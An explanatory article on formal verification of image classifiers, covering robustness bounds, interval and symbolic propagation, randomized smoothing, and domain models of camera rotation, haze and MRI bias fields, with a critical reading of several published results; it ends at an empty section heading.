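# Using medical imaging and driving knowledge to tighten neural network robustness bounds

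## What a robustness bound is and where domain knowledge enters it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a set, whereas testing can only sample from the set. For image classifiers, the property people most often want is robustness, meaning that small changes to an image should not change the network's answer. The demand is strongest in fields such as driving, aviation and medicine, where a regulator has to accept a system before anyone relies on it.

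Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign, and a network correctly answers "stop". If the camera then turns a few degrees to one side, the flat sign itself doesn't change, but its image slides across the frame and skews a little. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* to show how a single pixel changes as the yaw (the camera's rotation about its vertical axis) grows from 0 to 10 degrees. The pixel changes from black to white to grey because different parts of the sign pass under it.

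The property to prove is that the network's score for "stop" is higher than its score for any other sign at every yaw angle between 0 and 5 degrees. That range contains infinitely many angles, so no finite set of test pictures can prove the property.

### The margin, the ball and the three verdicts

A classifier $f$ computes one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. The classification margin of an image $x$ with correct label $y_0$ is the gap between the correct score and the best rival score:

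$$m(x) = \min_{c \neq y_0} \left[ f(x)_{y_0} - f(x)_c \right]$$

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, poses verification as minimising the margin over the perturbation set, meaning all the images for which the property has to hold. If the minimum is positive, no image in the set can change the answer. Verifiers seldom compute the minimum exactly. They compute a lower bound, a number that is provably no larger, and if that is positive the network is robust. Tightness matters because a correct bound can be too low to prove robustness even when the network is robust. If the true minimum is 0.5, for example, a lower bound of 0.1 is enough for a proof, but a lower bound of −0.5 is not.

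The standard perturbation set is the L-infinity ball, which contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some $\epsilon$, independently of the other pixels. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 1/255$ allows each pixel to change by one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image. The ball is easy to define and suits an attacker who can edit pixels at will, but it is a poor fit for a turning camera. A large enough ball contains the images that the turned camera would take, as Durand and colleagues point out, but it also contains far more, because it leaves out the constraints that define the turn.

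*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the annual competition for verification tools. Each query contains a network, constraints on the input, a description of the bad output and a time limit. If the tool proves that no allowed input produces the bad output, the property is certified. If it finds an allowed input that does, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. Otherwise the case stays undecided, because time ran out or the bound was too loose. A correct certificate or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

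That penalty protects soundness, which means that a verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier also decides every case if it has enough time. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the tool PyRAT claimed that it is sound, with bounds that always enclose the true outputs, and that it is complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Complete verification is NP-complete, and all the complete methods that Li and colleagues survey take exponential time in the worst case.

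Rounding can also undermine soundness. Proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, and Li and colleagues cite work that exploited the difference to fool complete verifiers. For the 2026 competition, the organisers ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed software version and required its input to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output missed the failure condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but the example could not overturn another tool's certificate. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in cases very close to the boundary may still change with the details of the arithmetic.

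### How a verifier computes the bound

Interval propagation starts with a lowest and a highest value for each pixel and carries both through the network one layer at a time. At a weighted sum, the new lower bound uses the low values where the weights are positive and the high values where they are negative; the upper bound does the reverse. A ReLU then sets any negative bound to zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

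Interval bounds can be too loose even with two pixels. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from 0 to 1, let the first layer compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and let the margin be $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$. The interval for $h_1$ is 0 to 2 and the interval for $h_2$ is −1 to 1, so the lowest margin the intervals allow is $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, which leaves the case undecided. But $h_1$ is 0 only when both pixels are 0, and then $h_2$ is also 0, so $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$ never occur together.

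Symbolic propagation keeps $h_1$ and $h_2$ as expressions in the pixels. When the last layer subtracts one from the other, the $x_1$ terms cancel, the margin becomes $2x_2 + 0.5$, and the bound is 0.5, which is exact. In a real network, the bound is no longer exact because ReLUs are not linear. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly bound each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of zero, it allows an output of 0.75, though the true output is 0. This slack accumulates from layer to layer. It shrinks when the ReLU's input range is narrower and disappears when that range stays on one side of zero.

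Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. When the first bound is inconclusive, the tool picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate problems. In each problem, that ReLU is linear. The tool bounds both problems, discards any it can prove, and splits the rest again. Once it has split every such ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising under such constraints) finds the exact minimum. This makes the method complete but slow, since each split can double the number of problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

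A tool can also split the input set and verify each part separately. For the turning camera, it might verify the network on angles from 0 to 2.5 degrees and then from 2.5 to 5. This takes little computation with one input, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

### Randomised smoothing and certified accuracy

All of these methods look inside the network. Randomised smoothing treats it as a black box. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times over, classifies each noisy copy with the original network $f$, and takes the most common answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, $g$. If the winning class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every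 other class has at most $p_B$, then the answer of $g$ stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$ the radius is about 0.64. For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could push one pixel across its full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 grey levels each.

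Unlike a verifier's guarantee, this one covers $g$ and not $f$ itself. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples (100,000 per image in the standard set-up of Cohen and colleagues) and abstains when the vote is too close. The resulting certificate holds with a stated confidence, 99.9% in their experiments. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produced a false certificate, not the share of perturbed images that change $g$'s prediction.

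Sampling also limits the radius. Even if $f$ gave the same answer everywhere, certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ at that confidence would take about 100,000 samples. But the method works for an $f$ of any architecture and any size.

Papers on both families of methods commonly report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies. For a sound verifier, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and attacks that search for counterexamples give an upper bound. A low value can come from a fragile network or from loose bounds, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. Each value also applies to only one perturbation set, so ranking certified accuracy against a change of one grey level above or below certified accuracy against five degrees of yaw means little.

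### The domain model

A domain model replaces the ball with a description of how pictures of this kind really change. It is a formula or program $G(x_0, k)$ that takes the original image $x_0$ and a few physical parameters $k$ and returns the image that the scanner or camera would have recorded. The parameters lie in a parameter range $K$, and the perturbation set is everything that $G$ can produce from that range:

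$$\{\, G(x_0, k) : k \in K \,\}$$

For the stop sign, $k$ is the yaw angle and $K$ is the interval from 0 to 5 degrees. The property is now that the margin of $G(x_0, k)$ is positive for every $k$ in $K$, so the only unknown is $k$.

To build the rotated image, Durand and colleagues compute which point of the original each new pixel came from. That point usually falls between pixels, so they interpolate among its neighbours. Some new pixels come from beyond the edge of the original, so even though $G$ is built on exact geometry, they still have to choose what it fills in there, such as black or a reflection of the picture.

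Haze is simpler. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, mix every pixel of a traffic sign with a fixed fog colour $C$:

$$G(x_0, k) = (1 - k)\,x_0 + k\,C$$

The image is unchanged at $k = 0$ and solid fog at $k = 1$. If the fog is white, with value 1, and the density $k$ is 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.1 rises to 0.55 and a bright pixel of 0.9 rises to 0.95, so the sign is paler but still legible. An L-infinity ball that contains this image needs a radius of at least 0.45. The same ball also contains an image in which the dark pixel is at 0.55 and the bright one is at 0.45, with figure and background reversed. A verifier using the ball has to rule out a misclassification of that image too, even though no weather could produce it.

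### Where the knowledge enters

Haze falls under the physics of image intensity, which covers changes in pixel brightness that leave objects in place. Other examples are contrast loss on the road and the smooth shading across an MRI scan that radiologists call a bias field. The turning camera falls under geometry, because it moves the object in the frame without changing the object's brightness. For a flat sign, a single projective map, called a homography, describes the movement.

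When a change has no convenient formula, engineers train a second network to produce the images and use it as $G$. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. In another, the generator draws a taxiway from an aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the environment, then passes the image to the network that steers. In both cases, the general verifier receives the generator and the downstream network joined into a single network with four or five inputs.

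Domain knowledge can also be a rule that relates several outputs. A stop sign is octagonal, so if one classifier predicts a sign's shape and another predicts its meaning, "triangle" and "stop" cannot both be right. Such a rule changes what the verifier must prove about the outputs but does not change the set of images.

Apart from such rules, most of the work restricts the inputs and then reuses a general verifier, so "domain-specific verifier" usually means a domain-specific front end. Durand and colleagues use "front end" for the part that models the transformation and "back end" for the verification engine. The back end usually needs some changes too. Durand and colleagues had to adapt VENUS to accept pixel bounds that vary linearly with the camera parameters, and Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou to accept the haze formula as a set of constraints, with one equation per pixel and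 the same density $k$ in each.

The back end can use only the parts of the domain model that are passed to it. The haze equations can be passed on without loss because each pixel is a linear function of $k$. By contrast, the MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues also describe, passes on only a range for each pixel. Its designers simulated small camera movements in a densely scanned room and recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier receives 5,376 independent intervals and no camera position, so it cannot use the dependence among pixels that the shared movement created.

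## When a smaller input set gives a tighter bound, and when the gain is lost

How much a verifier loses by receiving only a range for each pixel depends on the perturbation set, the propagation method, and which of three improvements is meant by a "tighter" bound.

### Three meanings of "tighter"

A bound can improve because the perturbation set is smaller. Excluding images that no camera would produce either raises the lowest margin in the set or leaves it unchanged. This can make the property easier to satisfy, so even a perfect verifier could return a better bound.

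A bound can also improve without a smaller input set if the verifier encloses the same set more closely. Durand and colleagues measured this for rotations of an image in its own plane. Their method encloses each pixel's changing value between upper and lower straight segments. They compared the area between these segments with the area left by an earlier method for the same rotated images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the area was about 7% smaller for a rotation range of 20 degrees and about 1% smaller for 5 degrees.

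Finally, "tighter" can mean a larger certified range in physical units, such as degrees of yaw. On handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues verified 76% of test images over a yaw range of 1 degree, 25% over 5 degrees and none over 10. Engineers can use such a range directly, but it depends on the network as well as the verifier. A 7% smaller area around the pixel values, for example, doesn't translate into a fixed number of extra degrees.

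### What a certificate for the ball covers

Let $D$ be the set of images that a domain model can produce and $B$ an L-infinity ball that contains all of them. Every image in $D$ is also in $B$, so

$$\min_{x \in D} m(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in B} m(x)$$

where $m$ is the classification margin. A certificate for the ball therefore covers every domain set inside it. The reverse doesn't hold, because a certificate for $D$ leaves the rest of the ball open. With counterexamples the direction flips: one found in $D$ also refutes robustness on $B$, but one found in $B$ may be an image that no scanner would produce.

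If a verifier has already certified the whole ball, a domain model $D$ inside that ball does not change the verdict. The model is useful when the ball contains real counterexamples outside $D$, or when the verifier cannot certify or refute the whole ball in the time available.

The argument holds only if $D$ lies inside $B$, and for many physical changes the ball has to be large. The haze of density 0.5 in the earlier example needs a radius of 0.45, so a certificate for a radius of one grey level does not cover it. A brightness shift of at most $b$ fits inside a ball of radius $b$, even if the camera clips values below 0 or above 1, because clipping only moves a pixel back towards its original value.

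Perturbation sets from the same domain model also nest when one parameter range contains another. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used this nesting to save computation in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. They tested a prototype Airbus network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft, at every combination of five levels of pixel noise and six levels of brightness change. A proof of robustness at one level also covers all smaller levels, and a counterexample also applies to all larger ones. Their program deduced 59% of the verdicts this way, which still left 13,231 queries for the verifier.

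The inequality above relates true minima, but verifiers mostly compute lower bounds on them, and these bounds are not guaranteed to rise when the set shrinks.

### Two pixels and one brightness shift

Take an image with two pixels, 0.5 and 0.4, and a network whose output is $x_1 - x_2$. The answer is right if the output is positive. The brightness of the whole image changes by some $k$ between −0.1 and 0.1, so

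$$x_1 - x_2 = (0.5 + k) - (0.4 + k) = 0.1$$

for every $k$. The shift has no effect at all.

Now suppose the front end passes on only a range for each pixel: 0.4 to 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.3 to 0.5 for $x_2$. The output then ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, and the proof fails. Better arithmetic would not help, because −0.1 is the true minimum over those ranges, reached at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, where one pixel has darkened while the other has brightened. A complete verifier would return this image as a counterexample, which is valid for these ranges.

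The possible images lie on a short line segment, but the front end has replaced them with their interval hull, the smallest box of independent pixel ranges that contains them. The hull discards the dependence among pixels that arises because the same $k$ changes them all, and no back end can restore that dependence. The same happens in the MetaRoom benchmark.

If the verifier receives $k$ itself, it can recover the proof in two ways. Symbolic propagation writes both pixels in terms of $k$, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves exactly 0.1. Interval propagation cannot cancel $k$, but the verifier can split its range. With three equal pieces, each pixel varies by only 0.033 either way within a piece, so the lower bound on the output is 0.1 − 0.067, or about 0.033, which proves the property. Splitting the box of pixel ranges would never prove it, because one of the pieces would always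 contain the counterexample.

Real networks have ReLUs, so suppose the network first subtracts 0.35 from each pixel and passes each result through one:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.35)$$

The input to the ReLU for $x_1$ is $0.15 + k$, which is always positive. The input to the ReLU for $x_2$ is $0.05 + k$, which ranges from −0.05 to 0.15 and so changes sign. The true output is 0.1 when $k$ is at least −0.05, and falls to 0.05 as $k$ decreases to −0.1. Interval propagation bounds the output between −0.1 and 0.25.

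Symbolic propagation needs an upper line for the ReLU whose input changes sign. The line rises from 0 at an input of −0.05 to 0.15 at an input of 0.15, which in terms of $k$ is $0.075 + 0.75k$. Subtracting it gives

$$y \;\ge\; (0.15 + k) - (0.075 + 0.75k) = 0.075 + 0.25k$$

Three quarters of $k$ has cancelled. At $k = 0$ this line gives 0.075, below the true output of 0.1, but its lowest value over the range is 0.05, which is the true minimum.

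Symbolic propagation can lose its advantage over intervals when both ReLUs change sign. With a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.35, the true output lies between 0 and 0.1, and interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.05. Symbolic propagation also needs a lower line for the ReLU on $x_1$, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. A slope of 0 or 1 again gives −0.05, while a slope of 0.25 gives −0.0125. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN, searches for good slopes and also splits the problem into cases. Splitting the range of $k$ at zero is enough here, because only one ReLU still changes sign in each half, and even interval propagation then gives the exact lower bound of 0.

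### Why interval propagation gains nothing from a brightness shift

Interval propagation fails in this way for a network of any size. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, proved this for a brightness shift shared by all pixels, the simplest of the smooth brightness changes they study. They add the shift to the front of the network as a layer with a single input, $k$. The layer's weights are all 1 and its biases are the original pixel values, so its output is $x_0 + k\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is an image of ones.

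Interval propagation gives the same output bounds for the extended network with $k$ between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ as for the original network over the full L-infinity ball of radius $\lambda$ around $x_0$ (the paper's Theorem 2).

The proof needs only the interval rule for a weighted sum. The extra layer has no negative weights, so its lower bound uses the lowest $k$ at every pixel and its upper bound the highest:

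$$\text{lower} = \mathbf{1}\cdot(-\lambda) + x_0 = x_0 - \lambda\mathbf{1}, \qquad \text{upper} = \mathbf{1}\cdot\lambda + x_0 = x_0 + \lambda\mathbf{1}$$

These are exactly the pixel ranges of the ball. Both calculations therefore start from the same intervals and apply the same rules to the same layers, so they produce the same output bounds.

The shifted images form a line segment, while the ball around them has as many dimensions as the image has pixels. The domain model still doesn't tighten the bound here, because interval propagation drops the shared $k$ at the first layer. The segment and the ball get the same bound for any weights in the rest of the network, so retraining can't make the two bounds differ.

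Henriksen and Lomuscio prove equality only for a uniform shift. They argue that similar reasoning applies to changes that vary across the image, and they expect loose interval bounds there too. When the extra layer is linear, interval propagation starts from the interval hull of the perturbation set. This hull is the ball for a uniform shift, but it is smaller for haze because white fog never darkens a pixel. Independent ranges are therefore enough to exclude the reversed image from the earlier example. Interval propagation thus benefits somewhat from a haze model, though it still loses the coupling.

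Symbolic propagation keeps more of the coupling, and a domain model also reduces the computation it needs. In the version that works forward from the input, each bound is an expression with one coefficient per input variable plus a constant. Henriksen and Lomuscio estimate that this takes about as much computation as $2(n+1)$ ordinary runs of the network for $n$ inputs. That is 1,570 runs for a 28 by 28 pixel image with independent pixels, but four for a single brightness parameter. Their tool also runs interval propagation and keeps the tighter bound at each ReLU.

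### How much the coupling is worth on traffic signs

In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) measured what a verifier loses at each of these stages. They changed the colours of images and represented the change as an extra layer at the front of the network, built from ReLUs so that existing verifiers could handle it. One of their networks is a small fully connected classifier for German traffic signs.

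For each image, the experiment measured the largest colour change that the verifier could certify in four settings: one radius for all pixels, a separate range for each pixel, the extra layer, and the extra layer plus splitting of the parameter range. It also included a search over a fine grid of colour changes for a misclassification, which puts an upper limit on any valid certificate. The table gives averages for hue (position on the colour wheel, converted here to degrees) and lightness (on a scale from 0 to 1).

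| What the verifier works with | Hue change | Lightness change |
|---|---|---|
| One radius for all pixels | 0.9° | 0.0025 |
| A separate range for each pixel | 5.5° | 0.005 |
| The colour parameter, through the extra layer | 46° | 0.134 |
| The same, with the parameter range split | 139° | 0.332 |
| Misclassification found by search | 143° | 0.365 |

The network tolerates a hue change of 139 degrees on average, so the much smaller figure in the top row is almost entirely due to loose bounds. For lightness, separate pixel ranges only doubled the certified change, while keeping the shared parameter multiplied it by a further 27. Going by Theorem 2, separate ranges probably helped so little because a change of lightness moves many pixels by similar amounts, so the ranges are not much smaller than a ball.

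The absolute figures somewhat overstate the network's robustness. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200 test images and compared the correct class with one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so a different wrong class might overtake the correct one at a smaller change. This has little effect on the comparison among methods, since all of them were tested on the same task.

Keeping the parameter isn't always enough. Mohapatra and colleagues also proved a limit on verifiers that replace ReLUs with straight lines. If such a verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, with one choice of lines, it also certifies every weighted average of those images (their convex hull). For a brightness shift, this adds no new images, because the average of two shifted copies is another shifted copy. But the average of two rotated copies is a double exposure, and over a wide enough range these averages can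 look like a different class. A single pass then cannot certify the range, however well the network handles real rotations.

Splitting the range helps here because neighbouring rotations resemble each other, and so do their averages. Without splitting, the traffic-sign network was certified for an average of only 0.041 degrees of rotation. Mohapatra and colleagues then cut the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 smaller ones. To save time, they computed the ReLU input ranges for each small piece, merged them, and used one set of lines for the whole half-degree. The certified rotation rose to 31.5 degrees, close to the 33.4 degrees at which the search found misclassifications. On CIFAR-10, the gap was much wider even with splitting, at 10.7 degrees certified for a small convolutional network against 30.8 for the search. We can't tell from those figures alone whether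 the bounds were loose or the search was poor.

### Did brightness shifts cause more failures than noise?

One medical study seems to contradict the subset argument. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, an unpublished manuscript on DiSanto's website, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam found more failures under brightness shifts than under independent pixel noise. They conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures, and that networks judged robust to noise may still be sensitive to plausible changes in exposure.

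The experiments used two datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. PneumoniaMNIST contains chest X-rays in two classes, and DermaMNIST contains skin lesions in seven. A fully connected network and a small convolutional network, trained separately on each dataset, reached accuracies of about 83% on the X-rays and 69% to 71% on the lesions. Each condition used 20 correctly classified images and two verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou. Marabou encodes the network as a system of constraints and had 120 seconds per case. Across 640 runs, the paper reports 416 proofs of robustness, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided cases.

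Each cell below gives proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases out of 40 runs, 20 with each tool.

| Network | Smaller noise radius | Larger noise radius | Shift of 5 grey levels | Shift of 10 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, fully connected | 40 / 0 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 30 / 10 / 0 |
| X-rays, convolutional | 40 / 0 / 0 | 38 / 1 / 1 | 31 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 19 / 15 |
| Lesions, fully connected | 38 / 2 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 33 / 7 / 0 | 26 / 13 / 1 |
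| Lesions, convolutional | 20 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 14 / 22 | 8 / 21 / 11 | 0 / 26 / 14 |

The noise conditions produced 39 counterexamples in total, and the brightness shifts produced 106. But the shifts were generally larger, at 5 and 10 grey levels for both datasets, while the noise radii were 1 and 3 for one dataset and 3 and 5 for the other. A shift of 10 falls outside a ball of radius 3, so a higher failure count for that shift is consistent with the subset argument. Because both the shape and the size of the perturbation varied, the larger size could account for the whole difference.

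Noise and shift had the same size, 5 grey levels, for only one of the datasets. If both tests used the same images and the shift lay inside the noise ball, then by the subset argument no image proved robust under noise could have a counterexample under the shift. The counts are inconsistent with this whichever dataset it was. If it was the lesions, the fully connected network had 34 proofs under noise, so at most 6 images could have counterexamples under the shift, but the count is 7. If it was the X-rays, the convolutional network had 38 proofs under noise, so at most 2 images could have counterexamples, but the count is 4.

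The counts have other apparent errors. For the fully connected lesion network under the shift of 5, both tools decided every case, and DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam report that the tools agreed whenever both decided. Each failing image should therefore count twice, making the combined number of counterexamples even, but it is 7. Their separate comparison of the two tools adds up to 406 proofs, 160 counterexamples and 74 undecided cases, which doesn't match the totals they give elsewhere. Some runs may have used different images, or there may be a simple counting error.

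It is also unclear whether the verifiers received the shared brightness parameter. The manuscript correctly defines the shift as one value for the whole image. But it describes the verifiers' input as lower and upper limits on each pixel, calls coupling "nontrivial to enforce in practice", and mentions no extra layer like the one Henriksen and Lomuscio use. If the verifiers received only pixel ranges, the "shift of 10" was a ball of radius 10, and its counterexamples may include images that no change of exposure could produce. In every row of the table, the number of counterexamples rises or stays level from left to right, as expected if size alone mattered. Equal counts at 5 grey levels would have been stronger evidence for this explanation, but the counts differ on at least one network.

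Subtracting the original image from each counterexample could settle this, because a true brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount, except those that hit 0 or 1. Until someone does that, the study can't support the claim that brightness shifts are more dangerous than noise of equal size. It also isn't good evidence that realistic perturbations are harder to verify, because the shifts that left more cases undecided (46 against 33) were also larger than the noise.

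The Airbus study is a cleaner comparison. Elboher and colleagues also used Marabou, but enforced the coupling through one extra input that adds the same value to every pixel. Their network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies each 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. They report brightness and noise results for 1,097 of the 1,145 correctly classified test images, those on which the analysis finished within its overall time limit.

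With brightness shifts of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Marabou proved 1,073 images robust and found counterexamples for the other 24. With independent pixel noise of the same size, it proved 14 robust and found counterexamples for 829, leaving 254 undecided. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is far more vulnerable to noise than to brightness. At equal size, no network could be more vulnerable to brightness, because the set of noisy images includes every brightness-shifted image. The size of the gap is still informative, and so are comparisons in which neither set contains the other. For example, brightness shifts of up to 0.5 produced 139 counterexamples, while noise of up to 0.05 produced 325.

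The proofs were also faster with the shared parameter. At a size of 0.1, Marabou took about 80 seconds on average to prove robustness for brightness and 1,887 seconds for noise. The exact ratio is uncertain because these averages come from only 29 and 10 proofs. The program deduced the remaining verdicts from other queries.

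## Brightness models for MRI scans and road images

For the runway classifier, Elboher and colleagues modeled a brightness change as one number added to every pixel. But in a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan, brightness drifts across the image, so the same tissue can look paler on one side of the head than on the other. A model of this drift needs more than one parameter, but far fewer than one per pixel.

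### Why MRI scans drift in brightness

An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and records the radio signal that hydrogen nuclei give off. The receiving coils pick up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue, and the pulses don't excite all tissue equally. According to VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verification toolkit NNV, uneven coil sensitivity multiplies the image by a bias field that varies smoothly in space. If the coils receive 10% less signal from one region, a bright pixel there falls from 0.8 to 0.72, a dark pixel falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and the black background stays black.

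Chest X-rays have bias fields too. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, attribute them to improper image acquisition and note that few researchers had checked how well networks perform on images that have them.

### The field as a polynomial

Henriksen and Lomuscio describe the field by a polynomial in the position of the pixel. In an image with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the value of a third-order field at row $i$ and column $j$ is

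$$B(a)_{ij} = \sum_{t=0}^{3}\sum_{g=0}^{3} a_{t,g}\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{g}$$

Each exponent runs from 0 to 3, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients. The coefficient $a_{0,0}$ sets the overall level, $a_{1,0}$ tilts the field from top to bottom, $a_{0,1}$ tilts it from left to right, and the others bend it. The domain model uses two such fields. It multiplies the image by one and adds the other:

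$$G(x_0, k) = x_0 \odot B(a^m) + B(a^a)$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $k$ consists of the 16 multiplicative coefficients $a^m$ and the 16 additive coefficients $a^a$. If $a^m_{0,0}$ is 1 and all other coefficients are 0, $G$ returns the original image. If only the two constant coefficients vary, the model reduces to uniform changes of brightness and contrast.

In their experiments, Henriksen and Lomuscio use only the multiplicative field. They let its constant coefficient vary between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and each of the other 15 between $-\epsilon/15$ and $\epsilon/15$. These limits allow more variation in the bottom right corner of the image than in the top left. In the top left, $i/n$ and $j/m$ are close to 0, so only the constant matters and the field stays within about $\epsilon$ of 1. In the bottom right, every power equals 1, so the other 15 coefficients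 can together add or subtract another $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, the field can range from 0.94 to 1.06 in the top left and from 0.88 to 1.12 in the bottom right. This difference has no basis in the physics of a scanner, and turning the scan upside down before verification would change which fields the certificate covers.

Research on training avoids this imbalance with a different construction. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) builds the field from a regular grid of control points and limits how far the field can differ from 1 anywhere in the image. But the control values are on a logarithmic scale, so the field depends on them exponentially. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) describes a search for harmful fields of this kind that follows the network's gradients with respect to the control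 points, then rescales the field to respect the limit. The network then trains on the result. This supplies hard training examples but no proof of robustness, since the search may miss a worse field.

### How the coefficients become the verifier's inputs

The original image is fixed during a verification query, so the coefficients are the only unknowns, and each pixel of $G(x_0, k)$ is a linear function of them. For example, suppose three pixels in a row, at positions $u = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$, have brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the first-order multiplicative field is $a_0 + a_1 u$.

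At the three pixels, the field has the values $a_0$, $a_0 + 0.5a_1$ and $a_0 + a_1$. Multiplying by the brightness gives $0.2a_0$, $0.8a_0 + 0.4a_1$ and $0.4a_0 + 0.4a_1$. An additive field $b_0 + b_1 u$ contributes another $b_0$, $b_0 + 0.5b_1$ and $b_0 + b_1$. Written as a matrix, the new image is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a_0 \\ a_1 \\ b_0 \\ b_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

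A fully connected layer computes this kind of product, so the matrix can serve as the weights of a new layer placed in front of the classifier. The extended network takes the four coefficients as input, and the original classifier receives the altered image. With the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), the new layer reproduces the original pixels. With (1.05, −0.1, 0, 0), it outputs 0.21, 0.80 and 0.38, making the left pixel brighter and the right one darker.

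The verifier now needs only a range for each coefficient, which is the same input format as an L-infinity ball. Any tool that accepts such a ball can therefore handle bias fields without any information specific to MRI.

For a 32 by 32 colour photograph, a multiplicative field replaces 3,072 pixel inputs with 16 coefficients, and the new layer has 49,152 weights. The same coefficients apply to all three colour channels, so red, green and blue change by the same factor at each pixel. This excludes changes in the colour of the light, such as the shift towards orange when the sun is low.

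Because the pixel values have moved into the weights, each image needs its own first layer. For a uniform brightness shift, Elboher and colleagues could avoid this. Their layer computes $x_i = x_i' + b$, where the original pixel $x_i'$ can remain an input alongside the shift $b$. One network then serves every image, and the same query can also include pixel noise. Their contrast model is

$$x_i = (x_i' - \mu)\,c + \mu$$

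where $\mu$ is a fixed grey level, typically the average brightness of the image, and $c$ scales each pixel's distance from it. If both $x_i'$ and $c$ could vary, the layer would have to multiply two unknowns, and most verifiers accept only linear operations. Elboher and colleagues therefore fix the image, build a separate network for each one, and note that there is no immediate way to add noise to the same query. The multiplicative bias field has the same limitation.

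A field above 1 can also push a bright pixel past white. Henriksen and Lomuscio deal with this by adding two ReLUs per pixel after the new layer, which together compute

$$\mathrm{clip}(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$$

Clipping changes a value of 1.12 to 1 and any negative value to 0, and leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged. The formula is exact, but each pixel whose range crosses 0 or 1 adds another ReLU that the verifier must approximate. A pixel of 0.5 stays within the limits when $\epsilon = 0.06$, so it does not loosen the bounds.

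Leaving out the clipping changes which images the certificate covers. Suppose a field of 1.1 multiplies a white pixel of 1.0 and a grey pixel of 0.5. The unclipped model produces 1.1 and 0.55, while an ordinary image file would store 1.0 and 0.55. The certificate would then cover the image with values 1.1 and 0.55, which the file format cannot hold, and might not cover the stored image.

### VeriNetBF and the 2022 competition

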